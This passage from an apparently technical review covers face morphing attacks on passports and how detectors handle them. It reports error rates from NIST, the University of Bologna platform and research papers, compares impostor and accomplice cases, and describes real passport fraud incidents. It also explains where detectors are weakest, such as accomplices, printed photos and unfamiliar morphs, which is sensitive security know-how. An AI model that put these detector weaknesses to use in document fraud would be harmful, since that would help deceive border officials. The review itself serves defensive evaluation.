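However, a matcher learns in training to ignore whatever does not help identify people, which can include flaws left by morphing. Di Domenico and colleagues show morphs that the 2020 detector passed as bona fide despite plainly visible flaws.

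### The impostor and the accomplice

Either the accomplice or the impostor may present a morphed passport, and a detector can do well against one and badly against the other. Most early tests used live photos of the impostor at a gate. But the accomplice may also travel on the passport, and will probably need to for years because it is their only valid one. A passport office that takes a trusted photo of the applicant also compares the morph with the accomplice, and a detector that worked there could stop the passport from being issued.

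The accomplice is harder to detect than the impostor because morphs often contain more of the accomplice's face. Di Domenico and colleagues tested four published detectors, and all of them got worse as the two photos became more alike. Accomplices also made up a larger share of the attempts when the photos were more alike.

Ismayilov and Spreeuwers measured the similarities with AdaFace, a matcher common in recent research, on FEI Morph, a collection built from photos of 200 people. They set the matcher's threshold at 0.33, which gives an FMR of 0.01%. The ranges cover six morphing methods.

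| Person in the live photo | Passport photo | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Honest traveller | Bona fide | 0.88 |
| Accomplice | Morph | 0.64 to 0.74 |
| Impostor | Morph | 0.37 to 0.45 |

All the averages are above the threshold, so an ordinary gate would usually admit all three people. An impostor's average is at least 0.43 below an honest traveller's, which gives a detector a wide margin for telling them apart. An accomplice's average can be only 0.14 below the honest traveller's.

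### Adding traces of blending

Di Domenico and colleagues designed ACIdA, a detector that handles the two cases differently. One part estimates from the similarity of the embeddings whether the live photo shows an honest traveller, an accomplice or an impostor. A second part uses the embedding differences alone, much like the 2020 detector. A third combines those differences with a neural network's analysis of blending traces in the passport photo. The final score is

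*S* = *p*(accomplice) · *S*(identity and traces) + [*p*(honest) + *p*(impostor)] · *S*(identity)

where each *p* is the estimated probability of that case and each *S* runs from 0 (bona fide) to 1 (morph). Suppose the first part gives probabilities of 0.7 for an accomplice, 0.2 for an honest traveller and 0.1 for an impostor. The identity score is an unsuspicious 0.3, but the combined score is 0.9 because the photo contains traces of blending. The result is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.72. A detector that used identity alone would have stopped at 0.3.

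This design shares some of the weakness of single-image detection, because blending traces matter most in the accomplice case, where identity helps least. If a new family of morphs leaves different traces, ACIdA loses part of its advantage with accomplices.

### Blending the photos a second time

*Face Re-morphing*, presented at the 2026 International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB), describes the opposite approach to demorphing. The software blends the passport photo with the live photo and measures how much more closely the result resembles the live photo than the passport photo did. The similarity should change little if both photos show the same person, but rise if the passport photo is a morph that includes the live person, because blending adds more of that person's face.

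An example with invented angles between embeddings illustrates the effect. Suppose the accomplice and the impostor are 90 degrees apart, and the morph is 30 degrees from the accomplice and 60 from the impostor. An honest traveller's live photo is 20 degrees from their passport photo. Each new blend lands halfway between the passport photo and the live photo, though real blends are less exact.

| Person in the live photo | Similarity before | Similarity after | Rise |
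|---|---|---|---|
| Honest traveller | 0.940 | 0.985 | 0.045 |
| Accomplice | 0.866 | 0.966 | 0.100 |
| Impostor | 0.500 | 0.866 | 0.366 |

The impostor stands out clearly, while the accomplice is much closer to the honest traveller. The real results follow the same pattern. On the larger version of FEI Morph, using a diffusion method for the second blend gave an equal error rate of 1.1% for impostors and 11% for accomplices. Using only the similarity between the two original photos gave 1.7% and 15%, so the second blend helped modestly. A GAN method gave 4.5% and 24%, which is worse than no second blend. The researchers suggest that the GAN changes the person's identity while rebuilding the face.

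They also compared the method with results that other papers reported on the smaller version of FEI Morph, though those papers may have used different test pairs.

| Detector | Impostor: equal error rate | Impostor: false alarms when 1% of morphs pass | Accomplice: equal error rate | Accomplice: false alarms when 1% of morphs pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demorphing (2018) | 2.7% | 5.0% | 16.0% | 61.8% |
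| Embedding differences (2020) | 6.8% | 29.5% | 17.8% | 77.0% |
| ACIdA | 2.3% | 2.7% | 10.2% | 33.3% |
| Face Re-morphing, diffusion blend | 1.0% | 1.5% | 9.9% | 72.4% |
| Face Re-morphing, landmark blend | 1.0% | 3.4% | 10.5% | 46.5% |

Face Re-morphing has about the same equal error rate as ACIdA on accomplices, but it flags far more bona fide photos when set to let only 1% of morphs through. A 2024 detector by Chengcheng Liu and others, which also combines identity with blending traces, had the lowest error rate on accomplices in the comparison, 7.8%, but its 3.7% error rate on impostors was higher than ACIdA's.

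Face Re-morphing with the landmark blend made no errors for either contributor on AMSL, a set of landmark morphs made from 102 people's photos. The 2020 detector was already nearly perfect on this set, with equal error rates of 0.3% or less, so AMSL can no longer be used to tell which detector is better. All the tests used digital images, and the researchers leave printing and scanning to later work.

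### Learning to rebuild the missing face

Since 2018, several groups have replaced the pixel subtraction in demorphing with neural networks that generate a face. Shukla and Ross (2026), in *Enhancing Single-Image Facial Demorphing using Multimodal Large Language Models*, trace the development from GANs to autoencoders, which compress and rebuild images, and then to diffusion models. Their own method recovers both contributors from the morph alone, without a trusted photo. For landmark morphs, more than 96% of its reconstructions match the right person at an FMR of 0.1%. NIST has added a demorphing track to its evaluation. But recovering a face from a known morph is a different task from deciding whether a photo is a morph, and many of these methods assume that every photo they receive is one.

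That assumption is a problem at a border, where almost every photo is bona fide. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers tested two earlier demorphing networks trained only on morphs. For honest travellers, the average similarity between the network's output and the original passport photo was about 0.65, compared with about 0.9 between the passport photo and the traveller's live photo. The networks had learned to remove the person in the live photo, so they partly removed honest travellers from their own passport photos.

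SFDemorpher alternates between two kinds of training example. Given a morph and a live photo of the impostor, the network must produce the accomplice's original portrait, and it is penalized if the output resembles the impostor. Given a bona fide passport photo and a live photo of the same person, it must reproduce the passport photo. One branch of the network processes the pixels of the two photos, and a parallel branch processes detailed feature maps from a face generator. The network merges the results, and the generator turns them into a portrait. AdaFace then compares the portrait with the live photo, and a low score means that the passport photo is probably a morph.

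About 80% of the training data came from computer-generated people. The researchers tested the system on three collections of real faces and on 13 morphing methods, 12 of which were not used in training.

| Collection | Person in the live photo | AdaFace alone | Demorphing (2018) with AdaFace | ACIdA | SFDemorpher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRLL, 102 people | Impostor | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.98% | 0.08% |
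| HNU-FM, 63 people | Impostor | 0.74% | 0.78% | 2.07% | 0.27% |
| FEI Morph, 200 people | Impostor | 0.20% | 0.25% | 2.25% | 0.25% |
| FEI Morph, 200 people | Accomplice | 11.88% | 13.56% | 10.50% | 5.33% |

The figures are equal error rates, and those for AdaFace alone are surprisingly low, given how often matchers accept morphs. They are low because impostors average a similarity of about 0.4, which passes the usual threshold of 0.33, while honest travellers in these collections average about 0.9. A threshold between those averages catches nearly every impostor and turns away almost nobody. On such photos, an ordinary matcher with a very strict threshold detects impostors as well as most specialised software does, so these impostor tests are of little use for measuring what the extra software adds.

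In the more informative accomplice test, SFDemorpher had about half the equal error rate of ACIdA, the next best detector, although SFDemorpher had not been trained on the accomplice case. When set to miss 1% of these morphs, it still flagged 21% of bona fide photos, compared with 34% for ACIdA and 45% for AdaFace alone.

Results also depend heavily on the matcher. When ArcFace replaced AdaFace, SFDemorpher's equal error rate in the accomplice test rose from 5.3% to 12.3%, worse than ACIdA's. The choice of matcher may also explain much of the gap between the two published results for the 2018 method on impostors, 2.7% in the older comparison and 0.25% here, though the sets of morphs also differed. Demorphing improves as matchers improve, without retraining the demorphing software.

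Ismayilov and Spreeuwers add that officers can look at the reconstructed portrait, whereas most detectors give only a score. The portrait is most useful at a gate. In the accomplice test, its average similarity to the hidden impostor was 0.44 to 0.54, only slightly higher than the 0.41 to 0.50 of the unprocessed morph. These morphs take the outer part of the head from the accomplice, so they contain no evidence of the outer part of the impostor's head. Searching for the impostor with the reconstructed portrait would therefore give an investigator little advantage over searching with the morph.

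### General-purpose models

*DifFoundMAD* (Gonzalez-Soler, Dörsch and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts one embedding from another, but takes the embeddings from foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images and then adapted to many tasks. A foundation model has not learned to ignore everything except identity, so its embeddings may retain traces of blending that a matcher discards. The researchers retrained only a small part of each network and tested on collections not used in training. At the strict settings that border control needs, the error rate was 2.17%, compared with 6.16% for the best earlier system.

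Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, can be used to build a detector without training a network. Ramachandra and Li (2026), in *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o pairs of photos with written instructions to decide whether the document photo was a morph. They had the model write 50 candidate prompts, tried each on photos of ten people, and chose the one with the best results, counting a missed morph three times as heavily as a false alarm. They then tested that prompt on 40 other people, using one bona fide pair and three morph pairs for each. GPT-4o judged every pair three times, and the pair was flagged if any of the three answers was "morph".

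| Prompt | Landmark morphs missed | GAN morphs missed | Diffusion morphs missed | All morphs missed | Bona fide photos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 34 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 70.0% | 0 of 40 |
| Chosen from 50 | 23 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 19.2% | 0 of 40 |
| Revised repeatedly by the model | 33 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 31.7% | 0 of 40 |

Rewording the prompt changed the miss rate by 51 percentage points with the same model and photos, so a poor result from a language model may reflect the prompt as much as the model. The zeros in the last column come from only 40 bona fide photos, so the long-run false alarm rate could still be nearly 9%.

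The chosen prompt focuses GPT-4o more on blending flaws and inconsistent texture than on identity. The model may therefore have worked largely as a single-image detector, but the experiment did not include a run without the trusted photo to check this. Ramachandra and Li think that relying more on identity might help it detect the landmark morphs it missed.

Only one dataset was available for the test because sending identifiable faces to an outside company requires the consent of the people shown. A passport office would also have to consider consent before sending applicants' photos to such a company. OpenAI can also change the model behind the name "GPT-4o", so results may not hold from one month to the next. Ramachandra and Li say that in decisions with serious consequences, such a model should only assist trained human reviewers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

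### Using the gate's video

Many gates record video of the traveller, but a standard differential detector compares the passport photo with only one image. In *V-MAD* (2024), Borghi, Franco and colleagues tested video-based detection on real operational data and found that using several frames improved detection, especially when frame quality varied.

According to Biometric Update, Nicolò Di Domenico of the University of Bologna told the May 2026 workshop that video-based detection can ignore poor frames or give them less weight. In a hypothetical example, a detector scores five frames of an honest traveller, where a higher score means a more likely morph and the threshold is 0.30. Three sharp frames score 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and two blurred ones score 0.70 and 0.80. Using a single blurred frame would flag the traveller, and so would averaging all five, which gives 0.39. Averaging only the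 sharp frames gives 0.15, which is below the threshold.

Extra frames can also help the impostor if a single match opens the gate. The benefit therefore depends on whether the gate uses the frames to detect morphs or only to make more attempts at a match.

*Every Frame You Take* (Di Domenico, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) is the official account of the IJCB 2026 competition on video-based detection, which received 24 valid submissions. Biometric Update described the results as promising. The ranking combined the equal error rate with the share of bona fide samples flagged at several fixed miss rates, over two datasets, so a detector could not win by doing well at only one threshold or on only one dataset.

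### Poor images and ten-year-old photos

Differential detection relies on two photos of the same person being similar when software compares them. Poor image quality and ageing make the photos less similar, and the detector may mistake the difference for traces of a second person.

The live photos in HNU-FM include varied expressions and partly covered faces, while those in FRLL show people smiling at the camera. AdaFace's equal error rate was 0.74% on HNU-FM and 0.08% on FRLL, though the two datasets also used different morphs. Ismayilov and Spreeuwers then degraded the FEI Morph images with noise, compression, changes in brightness, lower resolution and simulated printing and scanning. SFDemorpher's equal error rate in the accomplice test rose from 5.3% to at most 6.7%, with the largest rise coming from printing and scanning. This is encouraging, but they applied each change to both photos.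 At a gate, the two photos usually have different faults, such as compression in the passport photo and poor lighting in the live one, which could make them differ more.

In *Impact and Mitigation of Quality Degradation for Differential Morphing Attack Detection*, Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2025) studied how image quality affects these detectors. In *Quality-driven Adaptive Morphing Attack Detection in Operational Scenarios via Online Learning*, Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026) adapted a detector to image quality through online learning, in which a model continues to learn during use.

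Ageing has a similar effect, which a better camera cannot remove. In the second-blend example, the honest traveller's two photos were 20 degrees apart. If ten years widened the angle to 35 degrees, the second blend would raise the similarity by 0.135, more than the accomplice's 0.100. A threshold strict enough to catch the accomplice would then also flag the honest traveller. Pixel-based demorphing has the same problem, because at an assumed share of 0.5 it doubles every difference caused by ageing. The impostor also ages, which makes the morph a poorer likeness and the attack harder, so the main harm from ageing is more false alarms.

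The error rates for FRLL, HNU-FM and FEI Morph do not measure how a ten-year gap between photos affects detection, because the paired photos differ in expression, lighting or face covering instead. These tests are closest to the case of a newly issued passport. A passport office can compare two recent photos, but in an attack the applicant is the accomplice, whom detectors have the most trouble distinguishing from an honest applicant. At the border, the impostor is much easier to detect, but the passport photo may be ten years old and the live image poor.

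## Independent tests of detectors, and the part played by Frontex

Published error rates for the same detector can differ several-fold between laboratories, partly because each research group picks its own photos, morphs and thresholds. Two public evaluations, one run by the US agency NIST and one by the University of Bologna, take most of those choices away from developers. Developers submit their software, and within each evaluation the organisers run every program on the same images.

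### How NIST tests a detector

NIST opened its test in June 2018 as FRVT MORPH and now calls it FATE MORPH. Developers anywhere can enter free of charge (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*). They send NIST a compiled program, which NIST runs offline on its own computers. NIST labels each photo for the program as a digital original, a scan of a print or an image of unknown origin. The program returns a yes-or-no decision and a score from 0 (bona fide) to 1 (morph).

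The morphs come in three tiers of rising quality. The lowest tier holds morphs made with tools anyone can use, with flaws visible to the naked eye. The middle tier holds thousands of morphs researchers produced automatically. The top tier consists mainly of morphs finished by hand, which have very few visible traces. According to Ngan and Grother, NIST also keeps some of its morphing methods secret, so developers cannot train on their output.

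Scores from different detectors are not comparable, so NIST compares detectors at the same false alarm rate. It runs each detector on a large set of bona fide photos and finds the threshold at which the detector flags a chosen share of them. It then measures the miss rate at that threshold. One of the bona fide sets contains 1,047,389 mugshots, so a detector with a 1% false alarm rate wrongly flags about 10,500 of them.

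A set of this size also makes much lower false alarm rates measurable, since even 0.1% of the mugshots is more than 1,000 photos. NIST now ranks detectors on its leaderboard by their miss rate at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. A detector's miss rate at 0.3% is at least as high as at 1%, the false alarm rate used for most of the figures that NIST's staff quote in talks.

NIST's second large set contains 871,984 visa portraits. To test differential detectors, NIST pairs each portrait with a webcam picture of the same person, taken under time pressure with varying head angles, lighting and backgrounds. These pairs are the closest in the 2020 test to the images an automated border gate receives.

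The choice of genuine photos can greatly change a detector's test results. One single-image detector from Hochschule Darmstadt, a German university of applied sciences, wrongly flagged 71% of the genuine mugshots but almost none of the visa portraits at the threshold its developers had set. Another flagged 18% of the mugshots and 56% of the visa portraits. A passport office that bought either program based on its results for one set would have badly misjudged its false alarm rate on the other.

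In a supplement from July 2020, Ngan and colleagues found that some single-image detectors made fewer errors on photos with more pixels, but improved little once the eyes were more than 600 pixels apart. At a fixed threshold, however, higher resolution led to fewer false alarms but more missed morphs. An office that set its threshold on large photos and then received small ones would wrongly flag more applicants.

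The 2020 report counted photos that a program could not process as neither successes nor errors. On a set of 11,966 automated morphs, a camera-noise detector had the lowest miss rate, 88% at a 1% false alarm rate, but it failed to process 61% of the morphs. NIST publishes these failure rates separately and notes that such failures would create extra work in a real operation.

### The first results

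NIST's first report, in September 2019, covered five detectors and twelve sets of images. The March 2020 edition added eight detectors, and the results were still very poor. The table shows the lowest miss rate any detector achieved on the morphs NIST used for both classes. The best detector often differs from cell to cell.

| Morphs | Number | Single-image, 1% false alarms | Differential, 1% false alarms | Single-image, 10% false alarms | Differential, 10% false alarms |
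|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality, from a public website | 1,183 | 99% | 95% | 64% | 2% |
| Automated, four sets | 1,346 each | 89% to 93% | 98% to 99% | 37% to 46% | 12% to 16% |
| High quality, made by hand | 323 | 98% | 94% | 90% | 9% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, neither single-image nor differential detectors were of practical use. At 10%, differential detectors were clearly better, and their performance depended little on the quality of the morphs. Single-image detectors missed more of the crude website morphs than of the automated ones. Ferrara and colleagues had found something similar in 2019, when networks trained on carefully finished morphs made more errors on visibly flawed ones.

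All the differential results in the last column come from one Darmstadt program built on ArcFace, the matcher that the embedding-difference method of 2020 also uses. At a 10% false alarm rate, the program missed between 2% and 16% of the morphs, but at 1% it missed all of them. This can happen when the most suspicious 1% of bona fide pairs score at least as high as the morphs, because a threshold high enough to accept those pairs also accepts every morph.

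The same program shows how much tests on laboratory portraits can overstate a detector's accuracy. At its developers' threshold, it flagged 2% of the bona fide portraits behind the four automated sets, but 41% of those behind the hand-made set, 38% of the mugshots and 30% of the visa portraits with webcam pictures.

In an exception to the other single-image results, a detector from the University of Bologna missed only 5% of one set of automated morphs at a 1% false alarm rate. The university's researchers had developed the method used to make those morphs, although NIST applied it to photos they had not seen. The detector missed at least 90% of the morphs in every other digital set. Using unseen photos therefore does not make a test hard if the detector's developers already know the morphing method.

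NIST also printed and scanned 61 of these morphs and 64 bona fide photos. Six of the eight single-image detectors flagged at least three-quarters of the bona fide prints as morphs. At its developers' threshold, the Bologna detector had missed no morphs and flagged 64% of the bona fide photos in the digital versions, but on the prints it missed 49% of the morphs and flagged 5% of the bona fide photos. Its scores had evidently shifted towards the bona fide end of the scale, so the 49% partly reflects a threshold that no longer suited them. NIST had too few bona fide prints to measure a false alarm rate of 1%, so it reported miss rates at a false alarm rate of 10% instead. The lowest was 18%.

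### The 2019 Frontex conference

On 9 and 10 October 2019, a month after NIST's first report, Frontex held a conference on biometrics in Warsaw, with morphing as its main theme. More than 200 people attended, including officials, researchers and company representatives. The executive summary of the proceedings, Frontex's *International Conference on Biometrics for Borders* (2020), says one of the main themes of the discussion was that no available detector "came close to offering an acceptable operational solution" to morphing.

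This judgement is not a finding by Frontex, which did not present it as the result of a test. The summary gives no error rates or names of detectors, and according to the legal notice, the contents do not necessarily reflect Frontex's official opinion. The judgement does agree with the measurements that NIST had just published. In NIST's chart for the 323 hand-made morphs, all four detectors missed every morph at a false alarm rate of 1%.

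At the conference, Frontex's executive director, Fabrice Leggeri, described a biometric pilot at Lisbon Airport that tested recognising departing travellers by face and touchless fingerprints as they walked. He did not mention morph detection as part of it.

The participants wanted more testing, in the field or at sites that simulate it, and many saw Frontex as a natural leader for this work. They also discussed how to test detectors without breaching data protection law, since the photos are personal data. They thought the likely solution was to run the software where the images are held instead of sending the images to developers. NIST and Bologna both test detectors this way, and Frontex runs neither evaluation.

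The summary also called for companies to join a field that universities had dominated. NIST's 2019 and 2020 reports contain only university entries, and the first large improvement came from a company.

### Differential detection improves

*FRVT MORPH* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2022), presented at a conference in November 2022, compared NIST's results over three years on the 323 hand-made morphs. The table adds the figures from March 2020. All the figures are the lowest miss rates at a false alarm rate of 1%.

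| Date | Best single-image detector | Best differential detector |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 100% | 100% |
| March 2020 | 98% | 94% |
| September 2021 | 98.5% | 100% |
| November 2022 | 95.4% | 35.7% |

The differential result seems to get worse between 2020 and 2021. But the same program missed 94% of morphs in March 2020 and 100% in 2021, so NIST probably changed something in how it scored the pairs. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little.

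The drop to 35.7% is far too large to explain that way. It came from a single program by secunet, a German security company, whose previous version had missed every morph. The next best differential detector still missed 97.5%. With only 323 morphs, chance could move the 35.7% by about five percentage points either way.

On NIST's other sets, which by then included GAN morphs and printed photos, secunet's program missed between 9% and 36% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%, and all of them at 0.1%. Ngan and colleagues therefore named detecting morphs at lower false alarm rates as the new challenge for differential detection. The challenge for single-image detection was still to cope with unfamiliar morphs.

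Later figures from NIST are harder to line up, because they often come from talks and short summaries.

| Date | Source | Morphs caught at 1% false alarms | Morphs in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Ngan and colleagues | 64% | Hand-made |
| November 2022 | Ngan and colleagues | 64% to 91% | Several sets |
| November 2024 | Ngan | 64% | Not named |
| August 2025 | NIST | 72% to 90% | Several morphing programs |
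| May 2026 | Biometric Update, reporting a talk by Ngan | About 72% | Not named |

The 2024 slide gives a miss rate of 36%, the same as secunet's rounded result from 2022. The 2024 figure is probably that same result, in which case the two figures do not show that progress had stopped. The 2025 range comes from a press release that states the 1% false alarm rate explicitly only for single-image detectors, though it presumably applies to differential ones too.

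The lowest detection rate rose from 64% in 2022 to 72% in 2025, while the highest stayed at about 90%. This suggests that the hardest morphs have become easier to catch and the easiest are about as easy to catch as before. The 72% that Ngan quoted in 2026 equals the bottom of the 2025 range. It may describe the hardest set, a newer set or a different program, so it is weak evidence about progress since 2025. At that rate, the leading differential detector she described would have missed more than a quarter of the morphs.

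Single-image detection has improved less evenly. NIST reported in 2025 that the best detectors catch up to 100% of morphs at a 1% false alarm rate if they were trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall well below 40%. The Bologna detector showed the same pattern in 2020, though with larger errors on both familiar and unfamiliar morphs. Ngan told the 2026 workshop that unfamiliar morphs remain a challenge for single-image detectors.

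### Checking a vendor's figures

On its undated product page, secunet advertises a 94% detection rate for hand-made morphs in NIST's test, with a false alarm rate of about 4%. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the company reports an 82% detection rate for such morphs.

If the 82% figure is right, secunet has halved its miss rate on hand-made morphs since NIST's 2022 figure, from 36% to 18%. This is plausible, since NIST added newer versions of the program in February 2025 and January 2026, and 82% lies within the 72% to 90% that NIST reported for the best differential detectors. The report of Ngan's 2026 talk gives a figure of 72% but names neither the detector nor the morphs, so it does not contradict the 82%, and a buyer can't tell from the difference whether secunet has improved or exaggerated. Comparing 94% at 4% false alarms with 72% at 1% is even less valid.

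Secunet's claims about readiness went beyond the evidence. In 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia, Secunet, Tech5 achieve high scores in biometric benchmarks from NIST*, the company said its results were good enough for operational use at borders. At the time, its program missed about a third of the hand-made morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%, and all of them at 0.1%. Two years later, Ngan judged differential detection "close to valuable" and recommended silent pilots, in which the software runs without affecting any traveller. She was still recommending such trials in May 2026, with staff investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

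By November 2024, the companies Idemia, Neurotechnology and Vision-box had also taken part in the test. The Warsaw conference had asked for this wider commercial involvement, which makes the test a better guide to what an agency could buy.

### Searching earlier applicants' photos

Passport offices often hold a database of everyone who has applied before, which neither class of detector uses. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022) tested whether searching such a database could expose a morph. The search compares the application photo with every stored photo and returns the most similar ones with their scores. Many offices already run such searches to find people who apply twice under different names.

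The method uses only the two highest scores. The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 1, illustrate this for a database with one photo per person.

| Application photo | In the database | Highest score | Second highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bona fide renewal | The applicant | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Morph, renewal | Both contributors | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Morph, renewal | The accomplice only | 0.75 | 0.40 |
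| Bona fide first application | Neither | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Morph, first application | Neither | 0.41 | 0.40 |

When an honest applicant renews a passport, their new photo should match their own old photo very well and nobody else's. A morph of two people in the database matches both of them moderately well. If only the accomplice is in the database, the only sign is that the best match scores lower than it should, which ageing or a poor photo can also cause. In a first application, a search normally finds nobody, and a morph of two people who are not in the database gives the same result.

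Ngan and colleagues used eight search programs and a database of high-quality portraits of 1.6 million people from immigration offices. They made 40,799 morphs with one method and kept the 21,393 that fooled every matcher they tried. They then trained a small neural network on pairs of scores to separate morphs from bona fide photos. The table gives the results with the best search programs for renewals.

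| Photos in the database | Morphs caught at 0.1% false alarms | Morphs caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Several earlier photos of the applicant | 83% | 98% |
| One photo per person, both contributors present | 74% | 92% |
| One photo per person, accomplice only | 65% | 77% |

For first applications, the best result was 0.2% at 0.1% false alarms, which is next to nothing.

In the renewal test, the search caught 83% of morphs at a 0.1% false alarm rate, while the best conventional differential detector of 2022 missed every morph at that rate. Ngan and colleagues note that the search did better at this rate than many conventional differential detectors. Several earlier photos of the applicant give the search more evidence than one live picture gives a detector. But the two tests used different morphs and different bona fide photos, so their results are only roughly comparable.

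Several conditions favoured the search. The portraits were uniform and of good quality, which keeps honest applicants' scores high and makes a reduced score stand out. Morphs that failed against any matcher were discarded, which is sensible because fraudsters could not rely on them, but this also guarantees that the remaining morphs closely resemble both contributors. That resemblance produces the second score that reveals a morph when both people are in the database. The database also contained only bona fide photos. If an accomplice's previous passport photo had been a morph of the same two people, the new one would match it well and might look like an ordinary renewal.

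NIST has applied for a patent and offers the method for licensing. In *A Methodology for Detecting Face Morphing Using One-to-Many Face Recognition Algorithms*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka suggest that a gate that can query a central database could use it too. This would work best for a country's own citizens, because a border agency rarely holds the photo archives of other states.

NIST's demorphing track tests programs that recover the faces used to make a morph, instead of programs that detect morphs. In the single-image version, a program receives a morph and must return the original portraits. In the differential version, it also receives a trusted photo of one contributor and must return the other person's face. Ngan presented the track as new in November 2024. NIST's accuracy summary of January 2026 covers morph detectors and matchers but not demorphing, so the laboratory results remain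 the main evidence for how well demorphing works.

### SOTAMD and the Bologna platform

The European counterpart to NIST's test grew out of the SOTAMD project. The project's dataset, which Raja and colleagues described in 2020, contains bona fide and morphed photos of 150 people, in digital form and as printed and scanned copies. Some of the morphs were retouched by hand. The matcher tests of 2022 used the same images.

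BioLab, the University of Bologna's biometrics laboratory, has an online platform for evaluating detectors. Its *Differential Morph Attack Detection* lists the benchmarks for detectors that are given two photos. The digital SOTAMD benchmark has 3,000 comparisons with bona fide photos and 30,550 with morphs. The printed and scanned version has 10,960 with bona fide photos and 55,530 with morphs. Newer benchmarks come from iMARS, an EU research project, and the largest of these has 504,000 morph comparisons covering 16 morphing methods. Another set of iMARS benchmarks uses live images from real gates or from a laboratory that imitated one.

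Two of the iMARS benchmarks include only morphs with the highest attack potential. Three commercial matchers had to accept a morph against every available live photo of both contributors for it to qualify, with ten photos per person in one benchmark and four in the other. About a quarter of the comparisons in the larger collection met this condition. These benchmarks show how detectors perform on the morphs that would work best at a border, which an average over all morphs can hide.

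The platform differs from NIST's test in ways that affect the numbers.

| | NIST | Bologna platform |
|---|---|---|
| Main figure | Miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate | Equal error rate, and false alarm rate at fixed miss rates of 10%, 5% and 1% |
| Bona fide photos or comparisons | Up to about 1 million | 526 to 10,960 in the main differential benchmarks |
| Photos the software cannot process | Left out in the 2020 report, with the failure rate given separately | Counted as flagged morphs |
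| Repeat entries | NIST updates its report as entries arrive | Developers wait at least 15 or 30 days before trying the same main benchmark again |

The waiting time makes it harder for developers to tune a program by making small changes and checking the score. Bologna is less independent than NIST, though, because its researchers also develop detectors and several of the morphing methods in use.

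A detector's measured error rate depends partly on how the test counts processing failures. BioLab's *Result of algorithm MagFace 1 on DMAD-SOTAMD_P&S-1.0* reports an equal error rate of 4.8% for a differential detector on the printed and scanned SOTAMD images. The detector could not process 1.59% of the bona fide comparisons. Because the platform counts each of those as a false alarm, about a third of the false alarms in the 4.8% were processing failures, and no threshold could bring the detector's false alarm rate down to 1%. The rules of NIST's 2020 report would have excluded the failures from the error rate.

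A single-image detector failed on the same printed morphs. BioLab reports an equal error rate of 54%, slightly worse than guessing. The rate was 54% on the high-quality morphs and 56% on the low-quality ones, so visible flaws did not help the detector. On one subset of manually finished morphs it reached 84%, meaning the detector usually rated those morphs as less suspicious than the bona fide photos. Testing two programs is not enough to establish how the classes of detector compare, but the direction of the difference agrees with NIST's findings on printed photos and unfamiliar morphs.

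Results from the iMARS project look far better. Biometric Update's *Morph attack assessment platform, image quality research results encouraging* reports that six project partners submitted 34 single-image detectors and four submitted ten differential ones. The project aimed for single-image detectors to miss at most 10% of morphs with a false alarm rate below 8%, and for differential detectors to miss under 10% with at most 6% false alarms. Matteo Ferrara of the University of Bologna said that the partners had met both targets on every benchmark.

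These targets are much easier than NIST's. The 2020 Darmstadt detector missed 9% of the hand-made morphs at 10% false alarms and all of them at 1%, so success at the looser setting is weak evidence of success at the stricter one. It is also unclear from the report whether any single program met the target on every benchmark or different programs met it on different benchmarks. The partners belonged to the project that produced the iMARS images, while NIST tests on images that its entrants have not seen.

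Small samples add uncertainty to the single-image results. One of the iMARS benchmarks that BioLab lists has 205 bona fide photos. A detector that flagged 16 of them (7.8%) would meet the target, but 17 (8.3%) would be too many. With 16 false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 12%.

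## Cases found in the field

NIST and the University of Bologna test detectors on morphs made by researchers. Cases from passport offices, airports and visa systems show what people have tried in practice, but only a few have been described publicly.

The earliest known case predates the research literature. Germany's Federal Police discovered it in 2013, a year before "The Magic Passport" appeared, according to *Facial Morphing* (2019), a white paper from the identity company Idemia. A traveller presented a British passport on which someone had covered the holder's photo with a morph of the holder and the traveller. Document inspection can expose this kind of forgery.

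Idemia, which sells products that protect passport photos, reported that at least four European countries had found morphs in genuine passports, in every case by chance. The company considers these cases a tiny part of an enormous problem but gives no count to support this.

### The Peng! passport

In September 2018, the magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that the German activist group Peng! had obtained a genuine German passport with a morphed photo. According to a 2022 presentation by Ferrara and colleagues, the photo combined the faces of a member of the group and Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief.

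The Mogherini case shows that a German passport office accepted a morph. It can't be used to estimate a success rate, because it was a single success and the number of failed attempts is unknown. It also tested only the issuing office, since Mogherini was never going to travel on the passport. In *Effectively preventing manipulation*, the German government gave morphing as the reason for a later law that stops applicants from bringing their own photos.

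Ngan and Grother count the Peng! passport among the cases found through traditional border and immigration work. This is misleading, because the public learned of that passport from the press after it was issued. Their other two examples, from Slovenia and Australia, fit the description better.

### The Slovenian cases

In September 2021, the Slovenian police reported that officers at Ljubljana airport had detected more than 40 morphing cases in the previous 12 months. Biometric Update's *Morphing attack detection for face biometric spoofs needs more generalization datasets* repeats the police figure from a talk by Annalisa Franco but does not independently confirm it.

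The cases involved a paid service that helped Albanian citizens travel to Canada. Ferrara and colleagues write that the Albanians applied for Slovenian passports. Science Norway, which interviewed Christoph Busch, reports that each passport belonged to a Slovenian whose face was blended with the buyer's. The second account matches the usual method, in which an accomplice applies for the passport and an impostor travels on it.

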